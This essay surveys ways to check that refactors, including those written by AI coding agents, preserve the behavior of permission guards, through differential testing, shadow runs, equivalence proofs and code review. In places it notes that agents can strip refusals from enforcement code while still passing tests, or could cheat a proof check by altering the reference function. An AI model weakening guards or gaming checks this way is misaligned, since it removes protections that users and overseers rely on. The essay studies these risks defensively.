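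The open-source projects in the newer benchmarks are more realistic. They contain error handling and configuration, and some probably contain permission checks. But the researchers graded agents with tests, many of them written by the projects' own developers. If those developers never tested that the code refuses a certain request, an agent could remove the refusal and still pass every test. A benchmark's rate of broken tests may therefore underestimate how often agents change the behavior of enforcement code.

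In other ways, the benchmarks may be harder than refactoring a guard. A function like `permit` is a few lines long, while the tasks from Shi and colleagues cover many files. Dristi and Dwyer found that models changed the behavior of 22% of the short HumanEval functions they rewrote and 32% of the longer programs in another collection. The closest match to simplifying `permit` is GPT-4o simplifying HumanEval functions, where it changed behavior in 9% of cases. A current model would probably do better, although the rules about valid input would still hide some differences that matter in a guard.

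The benchmarks also don't record whether a change makes the code refuse too much or allow too much. Both would count as the same failure, so a rate of 9% or 1.3% doesn't show how many changes would have removed a refusal.

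## Running the old and new versions side by side

In differential testing, programmers run two versions of a program on the same inputs and look for differences. A team can use it to check whether a particular refactor changed a guard, which they can't learn from a model's average failure rate. The old version's outputs serve as the expected results, so nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand.

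### The procedure

The team first freezes the old version by storing a copy, with its libraries and settings, where the agent can't edit it. A script then generates inputs, runs both versions on each one and compares the results. For enforcement code, the comparison should cover return values, exceptions, changes to files or databases, and log records. This short script compares the first two for `permit`:

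```python
from itertools import product

speeds = [None, float("nan"), -1, 0, 99, 100, 101]

def outcome(check, args):
    try:
        answer = check(*args)
        return type(answer), answer
    except Exception as error:
        return type(error), None

for args in product(speeds, [True, False], [True, False]):
    if outcome(old_permit, args) != outcome(new_permit, args):
        print(args)
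```

The script can try all 28 combinations of seven speeds, two door positions and two override settings. With the faulty rewrite that contains `speed or 0`, it prints the six combinations where the two versions disagree. The rewrite newly permits movement in the three with a missing speed reading and newly refuses it in the three with a NaN reading. A team could block the merge if any movement is newly permitted, and ask someone who knows the machine about any that is newly refused.

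The script compares the type of each answer as well as its value because Python treats 1 and True as equal. Comparing only the values would miss cases where the rewrite returns badge number 1 instead of True.

Side effects take more work to compare. To test the rewrite that stopped recording refused attempts to open a file, the script would give each version its own empty log and compare the two logs after every call. The logs would differ after the first refused attempt.

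When a mismatch turns up, a tool can shrink the input to the smallest one that still produces it. Suppose the input has a missing reading, a closed door and an active override. The tool turns the override off and reruns both versions. The results still differ, so it keeps the simpler input. It then replaces the missing reading with 0 and the results match, so it puts the missing reading back. This can save hours on an access policy with 40 rules, though it saves little effort on `permit`.

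### Where the inputs come from

A fuzzer automatically generates large numbers of inputs. Many fuzzers track which parts of the program each input reaches and vary the inputs that reached new parts. Dristi and Dwyer tested their AI rewrites with Atheris, a Python fuzzer. GPT-4 had drafted the rules about valid inputs for an earlier study, and people had checked them.

A team can also record real requests and replay them through both versions. Alternatively, it can run the new version as a shadow on live requests, so that both versions decide but only the old one's decision takes effect. Real requests contain odd combinations that nobody would think to generate. However, they include few attempts to do forbidden things, and a recording made in a quiet month may not include any sensor failures.

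### How many runs are enough

Suppose each random input has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a mismatch between the two versions. If *p* is that chance, the probability that *n* independent draws all miss the mismatch is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 10,000 draws this is about 0.99, so the test has only about a 1% chance of finding it. To raise that chance to 95%, we solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The test therefore needs about three million draws.

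The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on the mismatch rate of about 3/*n* after *n* runs without a mismatch, because any higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of producing one. Dristi and Dwyer ran 2,000 inputs for each short function, so the bound is 0.15%, and a rewrite that passed could still behave differently on about one input in 670. The bound is only a rough guide for a fuzzer, which builds new inputs from earlier ones, so the draws aren't independent.

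Shadow running can take a long time to reach the required number of runs. If a machine makes 10,000 movements a day and its sensor drops one reading in a million, the team needs about 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one missing reading.

The bound also holds only for the distribution the inputs came from. If a generator draws only integers for `speed`, the faulty rewrite of `permit` never disagrees with the original. A billion such runs would give an upper bound of three in a billion on the rate of disagreement, which is correct for integers but doesn't apply when the sensor fails.

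### Aiming at the inputs that matter

A better generator produces rare situations more often. Suppose it leaves out the speed in 10% of draws and chooses the door and override values at random. When the speed is missing, the two versions disagree on three of the four door and override combinations, so 7.5% of draws expose the fault, and 39 draws are enough for a 95% chance of catching it.

The test inputs should also include the values at and next to each boundary. If a rewrite changes `speed > 100` to `speed >= 100`, the two versions differ only when the speed is exactly 100. A generator that picks evenly from all 32-bit integers draws 100 about once in 4.3 billion tries, while one that always includes 99, 100 and 101 finds the change almost immediately.

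Some faults appear only when another part of the system fails. To test the rate limiter whose rewrite treated every error as zero requests, the team can replace the database with a stand-in that sometimes raises `StoreDown`. When it does, the old limiter refuses the request and the new one lets it through. Other faults appear only after several calls in a particular order. The function that looked in its cache before checking for a revoked session goes wrong only if the test makes a request, revokes the session and repeats the request, so the test generator has to produce sequences of calls.

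The team can use the old code to decide what the generator should include, such as values on both sides of the limit in each comparison and an injected error for each call to a database or sensor. The team should read the new code this way too, because a rewrite can add new special cases, as `speed or 0` does.

### Amazon's random tests of Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Its engine reads the rules and allows or denies each request. Amazon keeps two versions of the engine. One is a short, readable model in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the other is the faster Rust code that applications use. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon runs both on the same random rules, data and requests and treats any disagreement as a bug. In a refactor, the old version of the code would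 take the place of the Lean model.

The hard part was generating useful inputs. If a generator makes policies, data and requests independently, the policies tend to mention users and attributes that don't exist, so most runs test only error handling. Amazon's main generator first creates a schema listing the kinds of users and resources and their attributes, then creates data, policies and requests that fit it. But these policies never trigger the error handling, so Amazon added a second generator whose conditions can be invalid. The team hoped the second generator could eventually do both jobs, but the first found bugs faster, so they kept both.

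Many of the tests checked very little, even when they ran every line of the code. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the main generator were simply "true" or "false". A later generator, which builds expressions of many types, reduced that share to 9.7%.

Amazon runs each test for six hours a day, and most tests cover millions of inputs in that time. The median run of the authorizer takes 6 microseconds in Lean and 10 in Rust, so three million comparisons take about 50 seconds, not counting the time to generate the inputs. There is therefore little reason to run too few comparisons on a small guard that doesn't touch the outside world.

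The tests had found 21 bugs by 2024. Ten came from comparing the Rust code with the model, and the rest from checks of general properties, such as whether printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. In one case the Rust code accepted internet addresses containing octal (base-8) numbers, and the model rejected them. This matters for access control because programs that read octal treat 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1, while others treat it as 10.0.0.1. In another case the model wrongly rejected a valid address.

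Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. In one, the Rust code mishandled `in`, the operator policies use to check whether a user belongs to a group, and the generators never produced an input that exposed the bug. Some of the others appeared only with malformed policies, and the generators built only policies with correct syntax. An integers-only generator for `permit` would likewise miss bugs that appear only with other types of input.

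### Shadow running on permission systems

GitHub used shadow running to replace the code that controls who can access its repositories, teams and organizations. In the talk *Easy Rewrites With Ruby And Science!*, Toth (2014) presented the completed rewrite, which GitHub had run alongside the old code in production. GitHub's *Scientist* (2016) describes the Ruby library that came out of this work. On each call, Scientist runs the old and new code in random order, records any difference and returns the old code's result. If the new code raises an exception, Scientist records it and keeps it from reaching the user. If both versions raise the same exception, Scientist counts that as a match.

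GitHub's sample mismatch record shows a lost refusal. When checking whether user 1 could pull, or download, repository 3, the old code returned false and the new code returned true. If GitHub had relied on the new code, that user could have copied files that the old check withheld.

GitHub preferred production data to tests alone because a large database contains mistakes that aren't in any specification. Users get used to how the old system treats those mistakes, and a programmer who doesn't know about them can't write tests for them. Most mismatches came from a bug or a missing behavior in the new code, but some came from errors in the old code or the data.

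Amazon Web Services later did this on a far larger scale with its own authorization engine, which handles more than a billion calls per second. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* how the company ran a new engine as a shadow of the old one throughout 2023, first on 0.1% of samples and eventually on all of them. The engineers had proved that the new engine matched a written specification, but the specification missed some details of the old engine's behavior.

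The developers had deliberately dropped milliseconds from dates and times in the new engine, because policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. Suppose a policy allows access until 0.5 seconds past noon, and a request arrives at 0.7 seconds past noon. The old engine refuses it. Without milliseconds, both times become 12:00:00, so the new engine allows it. The shadow runs exposed this kind of difference and others in wildcard matching and Unicode text.

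The eighth version matched the old engine on 10^15 samples. If those were independent draws, the upper bound on the mismatch rate would be three in 10^15, which still allows one mismatch about every four days at a billion calls per second. Amazon then began enforcing the new engine's decisions and ran the old one as the shadow for another month, found no differences and turned the old one off. This keeps the comparison going after the switch, but if the new engine wrongly allows a request during that month, the user already has access by the time anyone sees the mismatch.

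Few teams have this much traffic. A company with a thousand requests a day would need more than eight years to collect three million comparisons, so it has to rely mainly on generated inputs.

### Characterization tests and planted faults

When keeping the old version running isn't practical, a team can write characterization tests, which record what the old code does on chosen inputs and fail if a later version behaves differently. For `permit`, the team could save the old version's answers for the 12 classes of input and require every new version to reproduce them. An AI model can suggest the inputs, but the old code should supply the expected answers. Liang and colleagues recommend tracking these two roles separately, because a model that does both may get the answers wrong.

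Mutation testing plants faults in the code to check whether such tests would detect a change. If a programmer deletes the guard for a missing reading from `permit`, all eight tests with numeric speeds still pass. A test with a missing reading fails, because Python raises an error when it tries to compare `None` with 100, where the old version returned False. `permit` has three guards, so deleting each in turn takes three runs of the test suite, which a team can do before the agent starts work. Some planted changes don't affect behavior, such as replacing `speed > 100` with `speed >= 101` when speeds are whole numbers, so no test can detect them.

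In *SWE-Prometheus*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied both techniques to 60 open-source projects. They asked agents to improve each project's engineering, including its tests, documentation and structure, without changing its behavior. Where possible, the researchers built the characterization tests from the project's own tests. They confirmed that the tests passed on the original code, planted faults to measure the tests' strength, and reran the tests on the agents' changed code.

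| Strength of the behavior checks | Projects | Scored agent runs | Runs with broken behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the planted fault | 24 | 228 | 13% |
| Missed the planted fault | 27 | 247 | 8% |
| Ran but tested almost nothing | 3 | 28 | 0% |
| No usable checks | 6 | 54 | unknown |

The agents appear safest on the projects with the weakest checks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to weak checks missing some of the damage. Improvement scores were similar in all the groups, so the agents probably weren't more careful or doing much less on those projects.

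The breakage rates alone are weak evidence for that explanation. The difference between 13% and 8% is about 30 broken runs versus 20, which could be chance, and the projects may differ in other ways. Zero breaks in 28 runs is still consistent with a true rate of around 10%. The planted faults are more direct evidence. Only 24 of the 60 projects had checks that demonstrably caught one, so finding no breakage in the other 36 is weak evidence that the agent preserved their behavior. Checks that missed the planted fault did still catch about 20 broken runs.

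An agent can also avoid breaking anything by doing very little. MiniMax-M3 broke none of the 22 projects that all ten models worked on, but it improved them the least. Kimi-K3 broke one and tied for the highest average improvement among runs that preserved behavior. Each model had only one attempt per project, and the task was much broader than refactoring, so these results don't give a breakage rate for refactored guards.

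### Requiring an exact match

Some projects require the old and new versions to produce identical intermediate output as well as the same answers. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes using Claude Code and Codex to translate part of a web browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The work took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines. The two versions had to turn every JavaScript program into identical bytecode, the low-level instructions that the engine then runs. They passed about 65,000 tests without a regression, and Kling also browsed the web with both running in lockstep. Ladybird (2026) kept a setting that runs both versions and compares their output, and another that switches back to the C++ version.

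Comparing bytecode can reveal a difference before it affects anything users see, but it also limits how much the code can change. Kling made the Rust version copy patterns from the C++ version that he doesn't consider good Rust, and he put off the cleanup until the project is ready to retire the old code. A team could likewise move a guard's code first, using an exact comparison, and simplify it in a separate change.

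*RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied an exact-match rule to a coding agent that revises a robot's software. After failed trials, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed changes to the robot's skills and rules, and put each change behind a switch that was off by default. With the switch off, the software had to match the previous version byte for byte. Each change also had to pass unit tests and a critical review by other agents. The researchers then decided which switches to turn on, and in one round they enabled 41 of 55.

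A match with the switch off shows that a change has no effect until someone approves it, but it doesn't show what happens when the switch is on. Liu and colleagues couldn't require a match in both positions because their changes were meant to alter the robot's behavior. A team refactoring `permit` could, because a refactor shouldn't change behavior. The study is evidence that current agents can follow this routine, but it doesn't show that the routine protects guards, because the researchers worked mostly in simulation and on robot skills rather than permissions.

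### When a comparison misleads

Two runs of the same program can differ. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 741 pairs of runs used the same robot program, simulated starting scene and random seed. In 76 pairs, about 10%, one run succeeded and the other failed. At that rate, comparing old and new code would produce many mismatches even if the two versions were identical, and a guard that failed once in a thousand runs would be very hard to detect among them. Teams can reduce this noise by giving both versions the same clock time, random numbers and network replies. They can also compare the old version with itself first to measure the remaining noise.

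Hidden state causes a different problem. If the old and new rate limiters both add to the same counter, every request counts twice, and clients reach their limit after half as many requests as they should. Giving each version its own counter solves this, but the counters may differ after one mismatch, and that difference alone may cause later mismatches.

Some actions can't safely happen twice. Running two versions of a payment function could pay the bill twice, and if the new version deletes a file, the old one won't find it. GitHub therefore used Scientist only for code that reads data. For other code, a team can replace the action with a stand-in that records what each version tried to do. The comparison is easy for `permit`, which only returns a decision. It is much harder if the guards are in the middle of a long function that also moves the machine. Separating the decision from the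 movement would make the comparison possible, but that is itself a refactor that someone has to check by other means.

Differential testing also treats the old version's mistakes as correct. The old `permit` allows movement on a NaN reading, so the script flags the rewrite for refusing it. If a team tells an agent to remove every mismatch, the agent will put the old flaw back. If both versions allow movement on a NaN reading, the script prints nothing for that input. To find that flaw, the team has to test a rule that doesn't depend on the old code, for example that `permit` returns True only if the speed is a real number no higher than 100.

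## Proving that two versions agree

Two versions can pass differential tests and still differ on inputs nobody tried. An equivalence checker tries to prove that they give the same result on every input in a stated model. For a short guard, this can take ten lines of code.

### Why guards are within reach

No tool can do this for every pair of programs. Take any program P, and consider two guards that receive a whole number `n`. The old one always refuses. The new one runs P for `n` steps and permits the action if P has finished by then:

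```python
def old_guard(n): return False
def new_guard(n): return finishes_within(P, n)
```

Both guards always return an answer, and they agree on every `n` exactly when P never finishes. A tool that could compare any two guards could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes. No procedure can do that, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

An equivalence checker therefore returns a proof, an input on which the versions differ, or no answer. How often it gives no answer depends on the code, and many guards are easy to check. `permit`, for example, has no loops, calls no other function and returns yes or no. Code without loops or recursion has a finite number of paths, and one logical formula can describe them all without listing them. McCabe's 25 consecutive ifs have 33.5 million paths, but the formula needs only 25 conditions.

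Comparing two versions is also easier than proving one version correct. *Regression verification* (Godlin and Strichman) gives three reasons: nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem splits naturally into smaller ones, and in most practical cases a tool can automatically find the fact it needs to prove that two loops agree. According to *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (Strichman and Veitsman, 2016), the effort depends on how much the two programs differ in meaning, not on their size. A small refactor in a large file can therefore take little effort to check.

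### Asking a solver about `permit`

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. This script describes the original `permit` and the faulty rewrite to Z3, a solver from Microsoft:

```python
from z3 import *

missing, door_open, override = Bools("missing door_open override")
speed = Int("speed")
door_ok = Or(override, Not(door_open))

old = And(Not(missing), speed <= 100, door_ok)
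new = And(If(missing, 0, speed) <= 100, door_ok)

solve(old != new)
```

The variable `missing` is true when no reading arrived, and `If(missing, 0, speed)` stands for `speed or 0`. The last line has the solver search for values on which the two formulas differ. One example is a missing speed with the door closed and the override off, where the old version refuses and the new one permits. For a correct rewrite, the solver would report that no such values exist, which would prove that the formulas agree on all inputs, including infinitely many speeds.

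Now suppose the person writing the script assumes that `speed` is always an integer and leaves out `missing`. Both formulas become `And(speed <= 100, door_ok)`, and the solver finds no difference. The proof is valid for every integer, but the faulty rewrite passes because the model doesn't include a dead sensor. A test generator that produces only integers would miss the fault too, but the proof may be more misleading, since a reviewer who reads "proved equivalent" in a pull request has little reason to check further.

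### What a model can leave out

Even integers can behave differently in different programming languages. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a C function that returns `n + 1` into Python, and all three wrote `n + 1`. But Python's integers can grow without limit, while in C a sum that is too large for its type has no defined result.

A guard can behave differently under machine arithmetic than it would with mathematical integers. Suppose a C program permits a movement if `speed + margin <= 100`, and an agent rewrites the condition as `speed <= 100 - margin`. A solver that uses mathematical integers will prove the two conditions equivalent. But on a machine where oversized sums wrap around to negative numbers, a faulty sensor that reports the largest 32-bit value makes `speed + margin` negative, so the old guard permits the movement and the new one blocks it. To find that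 case, the solver needs to model 32-bit arithmetic.

For `permit`, a fuller model would include NaN readings and treat a crash as a third outcome besides permitting and refusing. If the guard writes a log, the model must include that too. Each addition makes the proof harder, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. If the same agent writes both the rewrite and the model, it can build the same wrong assumption about the sensor into both. A team can avoid this by settling the list of inputs and outcomes before the agent starts, or by using a tool that translates both versions directly from the source code.

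### Allowing nothing new

The query `old != new` treats every difference as a failure. For safety, a one-way property called refinement is often enough: the new version allows nothing the old version refused. To check it, one asks the solver for an action that the new version permits and the old one refuses:

```python
solve(And(new, Not(old)))
```

If there is no such action, the new guard is at least as strict as the old one. Unlike the original, the one-line rewrite that begins `speed is not None and speed <= 100` rejects every NaN reading. In a model that includes NaN, it therefore fails the equivalence check but passes the refinement check, so the team can keep the safer behavior.

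Refinement is too weak to be the only requirement, because a guard that always returns False satisfies it. If `permit` did this, the operator would notice at once that the machine no longer moves. But other guards can do harm by refusing. Suppose the controller also has a function `may_stop(user)`, which keeps passers-by from halting the production line, and an agent rewrites it to refuse whenever the user database is down. The rewrite is a refinement, but during an outage it leaves an operator unable to stop a press that has caught someone's sleeve. A rate limiter that becomes stricter may also drop an alarm message.

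For a stop command or an alarm, the query should instead look for actions that the old version permitted and the new one refuses. Somebody therefore has to decide, for each action, whether it is dangerous to permit it wrongly or to refuse it wrongly. If both are dangerous, as with aircraft controls, the team needs full equivalence, and any intended improvement should go in a separate change.

*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to weaken full equivalence. Conditional equivalence requires the two versions to agree only where the old one satisfied a chosen property, and the comparison can also ignore outputs that no caller reads. In the paper's example, a function shrinks a box but fails to reduce its height. A fix that corrects the height passes if the caller reads only the width. This suits bug fixes but needs care with guards.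 If the calling code reads only a guard's yes-or-no result, a rewrite that stops logging refusals would also pass.

Strichman and Veitsman use partial equivalence, which compares only runs that finish. A rewrite of `permit` that hangs on a missing reading would count as equivalent. The hang is harmless if the controller waits for `permit` to return, but dangerous if the controller times out after a second and moves the machine anyway.

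### Loops, calls and memory

Larger guards call other functions, go through lists of rules and look up users in stored data. Researchers have developed several ways to compare such code.

Regression verification checks a program one function at a time. In an abstract on Microsoft's website, Strichman explains that once the tool has proved two versions of a function equal, it replaces both with an "uninterpreted function". The solver then assumes only that the function gives equal results for equal inputs. If both versions of a guard call the same `door_ok` with the same arguments, the solver can treat the results as equal without analyzing the code of `door_ok`. This occasionally causes a false alarm. For example, changing `larger(a, b)` to `larger(b, a)` doesn't affect the result, but the solver can't prove that without the code of `larger`.

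The same trick works for loops. In the permission check that applies the first matching rule, an agent changed `break` to `continue`. The tool treats the loop as a function that processes one rule and then calls itself on the rest of the list. It assumes that the two versions agree on the rest and checks a single step. That step fails because only the version with `break` stops at a match, so the tool cannot prove that the versions agree.

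SymDiff, a tool by Shuvendu Lahiri and colleagues at Microsoft, can compare two versions of a function using relations weaker than equality. As Charalambous and colleagues explain, it connects the versions with a statement about the inputs and outputs of both. For two rate limiters, a useful statement would be "the new count is never lower than the old one". If that holds before and after every call, and both refuse at the same limit, the new limiter can't allow a request that the old one would have refused, even if the counts differ.

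Lahiri and colleagues built differential assertion checking on this idea. It looks for an input on which the old version satisfied an assertion and the new version violates it. The method merges the two versions into one program so that an ordinary single-program verifier can check them. They tried it on code with known memory errors, including excerpts of 50 to 100 lines from Apache and sendmail, and automatically proved that patched versions added no new errors of that kind. A team could use it for `permit` by placing an assertion just before the movement, such as "the door is closed or the override is on". The checker would then report a rewrite only if it introduced a new violation.

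Differential symbolic execution, introduced by Suzette Person and colleagues in 2008, runs both versions on symbols that stand for any value. It records the effects of each path through the code and the condition for taking it. Comparing these records can produce a description of all the inputs on which the versions differ. For the faulty `permit`, this would be "the speed is missing, and the door is closed or the override is on", which gives a developer more information than a single example.

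Translation validation comes from work on compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. Proving that a compiler is always right is hard, so a checker compares the code before and after each run. The same approach can be used on an agent, which is in effect an unreliable compiler, but it leaves many cases undecided. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alive2, a checker for the LLVM compiler project, accepted only 38.2% of the test programs in one study of AI rewrites.

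The techniques differ in how they treat the hard parts of a program:

| Technique | Loops | Calls | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression verification | Turns them into recursive functions | Replaces functions already proved equal with one unknown function | Compares the data each function changes; linked data is difficult |
| SymDiff and differential assertion checking | Unrolls them a fixed number of times or turns them into recursive procedures | Uses a statement that relates both versions | Treats memory as arrays from addresses to values |
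| Differential symbolic execution | Follows a limited number of rounds | Uses summaries, and skips unchanged code | Records what each path writes |
| Translation validation in Alive2 | Unrolls them a fixed number of times | Assumes that matching calls return the same result | Models memory as separate blocks |

Unrolling a loop means writing out its rounds one after another. If a checker unrolls ten rounds of a loop over access rules, its proof doesn't cover a policy with eleven rules.

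### Amazon's verified authorization engine

Amazon Web Services deployed a new authorization engine in 2024, after the long shadow run. It is the largest example of a verified replacement for a working guard. Chakarov and colleagues describe four years of work on it. Amazon wanted the new engine to make the same decisions as the old one and to be easier to change safely.

The team first considered verifying the old Java code directly, but the tools of the time handled its exceptions and changing data poorly. So they wrote the new engine in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and translated the result into Java. For each part of the engine they wrote a short, readable version that serves as the specification, and a fast version with a proof that it returns the same value as the first on every input.

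For example, the specification matches text against a wildcard pattern, such as `photo-*.jpg`, in a few lines of code that can take exponential time to run. The fast version of that code takes only quadratic time, but it is 220 lines long, and 111 of those lines exist only for the proof. The team also proved 52 general properties of the specification, including that a rule denying a request overrides every rule allowing it.

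In total, 2,751 lines of implementation needed 11,570 lines of specification and proof. Another 1,557 lines describe how Java's standard libraries behave, and the proofs assume those descriptions are correct.

No proof shows that the new engine agrees with the old one. The team wrote the specification by reading the old code and its documentation, then tested whether the two engines agreed. Early random tests exposed 13 differences. The shadow run exposed seven more, including the dropped milliseconds, and all seven came from the specification. The team found no errors in the proofs or the tools.

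To make the engine faster, the engineers later rewrote parts of it and proved the new code against the unchanged specification. They never observed an optimization that changed a decision, and the engine became about three times as fast as the old one.

The proofs needed constant maintenance. Most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, which delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team reduced the problem by writing out steps that the verifier had previously found automatically. In the text-handling module, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100.

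Checking the rules takes much less work than checking the engine that applies them. Amazon designed its policy language Cedar so that a tool can translate any set of policies into logic. The talk abstract *Cedar* explains that an analyst can then confirm that a refactored set grants the same permissions as before. A team that moves its access rules from ordinary code into such a language gets this check without building its own model, but it still has to verify the move.

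### Proofs written by AI

Few teams have four years to write a proof. AI models can now write much of such a proof, and nobody has to trust them, because a separate program checks every step.

Ye and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, make functions faster and prove that each new version equals the old one. The functions and proofs were in Lean, the language Amazon uses for its model of Cedar. The agent succeeded on 156 of 189 standalone functions. It also produced 92 rewrites with proofs in 17 applications. To keep the agent from cheating, the final check ran in a fresh copy of the project, where the agent could not alter the old function or add unproved assumptions.

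Speeding up code is riskier than tidying it, so a similar agent could probably prove that many simple refactors of guards preserve behavior. In Lean, a function's value can include errors and stored state. Therefore, if an agent moved a cache lookup ahead of the check for a revoked session, as in the earlier example, the two versions would be unequal, and it couldn't prove that they match. But the method doesn't cover reading or writing files or network data, so it wouldn't detect a missing log file entry.

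Most software isn't written in Lean, either. Ye and colleagues first had agents translate the 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust, and could check those translations only by testing them. Across 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 88% of the tests that the originals passed. The proofs only relate one Lean version to another, so they would not reveal a guard that was lost in translation. The optimized applications also took nearly seven times as long to run as the originals.

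In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models to prove that 200 pairs of small programs were equivalent. The models had to break each pair into matching fragments and state what must hold before and after each one. A checker then tested the statements and how they fit together, and accepted 56.4% of the first attempts. When the models received the checker's error messages and could try again, the share rose to about 80%. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 54.5% to 97.5%, and GPT-6.1-Sol from 94% to above 97%.

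One case shows why an explanation in ordinary language isn't enough. Two programs draw a row of pixels. One resets its variables `x` and `y` at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next. Opus 5.5 correctly called them equivalent but wrongly claimed in its explanation that `x` and `y` match at the start of every round. In one run, they were (0, 0) in the first program and (5, 0) in the second at the start of a round. When Opus wrote a formal proof, it had to state exactly what holds there, and it found a correct statement with three cases. The models also made mistakes as judges, accepting 27 of 411 individual claims that the solver had refuted.

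The 200 pairs use only whole numbers, assignments, conditions and loops, so they are far simpler than most production code. The solver mostly worked with 16-bit numbers and unrolled loops 10 to 80 times, so some accepted proofs hold only within those limits. Every pair was equivalent, so the results measure how often models can prove equivalence when it holds.

Charalambous and colleagues use the AI only to propose contracts, which are short statements of what a function requires and guarantees. A verifier checks each contract against the old code and rejects it if it is wrong. The tool then uses the accepted contract in place of the old function when it compares versions. On a standard collection of C programs, the tool never reported a false equivalence, and it found nine pairs that the collection wrongly listed as equivalent.

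### What the proofs cost

The experiments by Wang and colleagues cost about $3,900 in total at list prices, or roughly $1.20 per pair of programs for GPT-6.1-Sol and $6.60 for Opus 5.5, including the other tests they ran on each pair. These amounts are trivial for a guard that protects a machine or a hospital's records.

Larger proofs now take less work too. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 6,000 lines of proof that part of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs.

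Human experts had needed several months for a comparable proof of about 4,200 lines, according to the same experience report (2026). The people who guided the model wrote none of its proof themselves. In slides from a June 2026 talk published by Lean (2026), Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's encryption library SymCrypt, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." New proof strategies still need human insight, according to the slides.

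A proof also has to keep working after the next refactor. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, made small behavior-preserving changes to Lean programs and checked whether existing proofs of correctness still worked. After they moved part of a function into a helper, only 4% of the human-written proofs and 13–27% of the AI-written ones still worked. Changing a single name, however, repaired 51 of 54 eligible human-written proofs and 58 of 85 eligible AI-written ones.

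To confirm that their changes preserved behavior, Mandiga and Li had Lean try a fixed list of proof steps, without AI. This worked for 178 of 179 functions whose body moved into a helper, and for all 32 in which they inverted a condition and swapped its branches. It worked for only 50 of 122 swaps such as `a + b` to `b + a`, and failed on the rest mostly because those functions were recursive. The equivalence proof for the most common edits to a loop-free guard may therefore need neither an expert nor a model. Someone who knows what the sensor does when it fails must still decide what the proof should cover.

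### Edits that follow fixed rules

Another approach is to restrict the edit itself. A refactoring command in a code editor checks its preconditions, the facts Opdyke listed for each operation, and then applies a fixed transformation. If the preconditions are complete and the command is correct, every use of it preserves behavior, so nobody has to prove each result separately.

Agents can call these commands too. Kiro's *Refactoring made right* describes how Amazon's coding agent uses the editor's tools to rename symbols and move files. In one example, a function's name appeared in eight references and three imports across four files. An agent that searched for the name and edited the text missed some of them, while the rename tool updated them all in one step. The agent can also use the tool when nobody has asked for a rename, such as when a linter objects to a function's name. Like sketch.dev's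 clipboard, these tools keep the agent from mistyping code that should stay the same.

The tools cover only some edits, however. Kiro's two commands rename and move things, but neither would simplify the conditions in `permit`. An agent still has to write new code for that, and a solver or a differential test has to check it.

Refactoring commands also have bugs, because complete preconditions are hard to write. Gheyi and colleagues cite a study that examined five large Java projects and found 77 refactoring bugs in the Eclipse editor. In one Eclipse bug, a command moved a function from a class to its subclass. The function contained the call `super.k()`, which runs the parent class's version of `k`. After the move, the call referred to a different parent class. The program still compiled, but it printed 20 instead of 10. If `k` had been a permission check, the program would have started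 applying a different check.

The command that moved an array lookup out of its protecting condition made a mistake that could also affect `permit`. In Python, it would look like this:

```python
if speed is None or speed > 100: return False            # before
if bad_reading(speed is None, speed > 100): return False  # after
```

The first line never compares a missing speed with 100, because Python stops at the first true condition. The second line evaluates both arguments before it calls `bad_reading`, so a missing speed raises an error where the old code refused. If the controller treats an error as permission to move, the machine moves. Even experienced developers of the editor didn't understand the problem from the first bug report.

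SafeRefactor, a research tool for Java, looks for such bugs by generating tests and running them on the program before and after a refactoring. It works without a list of the preconditions, but like any test generator, it can miss a difference.

A faulty command is still easier to deal with than a faulty rewrite by an agent. The command makes the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up, so one bug report and one fix can protect everyone who uses it. An agent may write different code each time it gets the same request, as Trail of Bits points out, so a correct result today is weaker evidence that the next one will be correct.

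## What human and AI reviewers catch

A team with neither a proof nor a side-by-side test relies on a reviewer to notice that a refactor has weakened a guard. Public repositories record whether a project merged a change, how long that took and sometimes why the project rejected it. Researchers can study reviewers' decisions from these records, but not how closely the reviewers read the code.

### Refactors that projects merged

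Almukhtar and colleagues studied 438 Python refactoring pull requests written by AI agents. Projects merged 322 of them (73.5%) and closed another 84 without merging, often giving no reason. Of the merged pull requests, 129 introduced warnings from Pylint, a code-quality linter, and 27 introduced warnings from Bandit, a security linter.

Those 27 merges weren't necessarily mistakes. Bandit's most common new warning concerned asserts, and adding an assert can make code safer. Some of the pull requests also removed older warnings. If a project doesn't run Bandit, its reviewers never see the warnings. Still, the merges show that these projects didn't require a clean security scan before merging.

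### Pull requests about security

Reviewers are presumably most alert when a pull request is openly about security. Two studies examined such pull requests in the AIDev dataset. For *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched for words such as "vulnerability" and "authentication", checked the matches by hand, and found 1,293 pull requests by agents. For *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used a different word list, had a Gemini model check the matches, and found 675.

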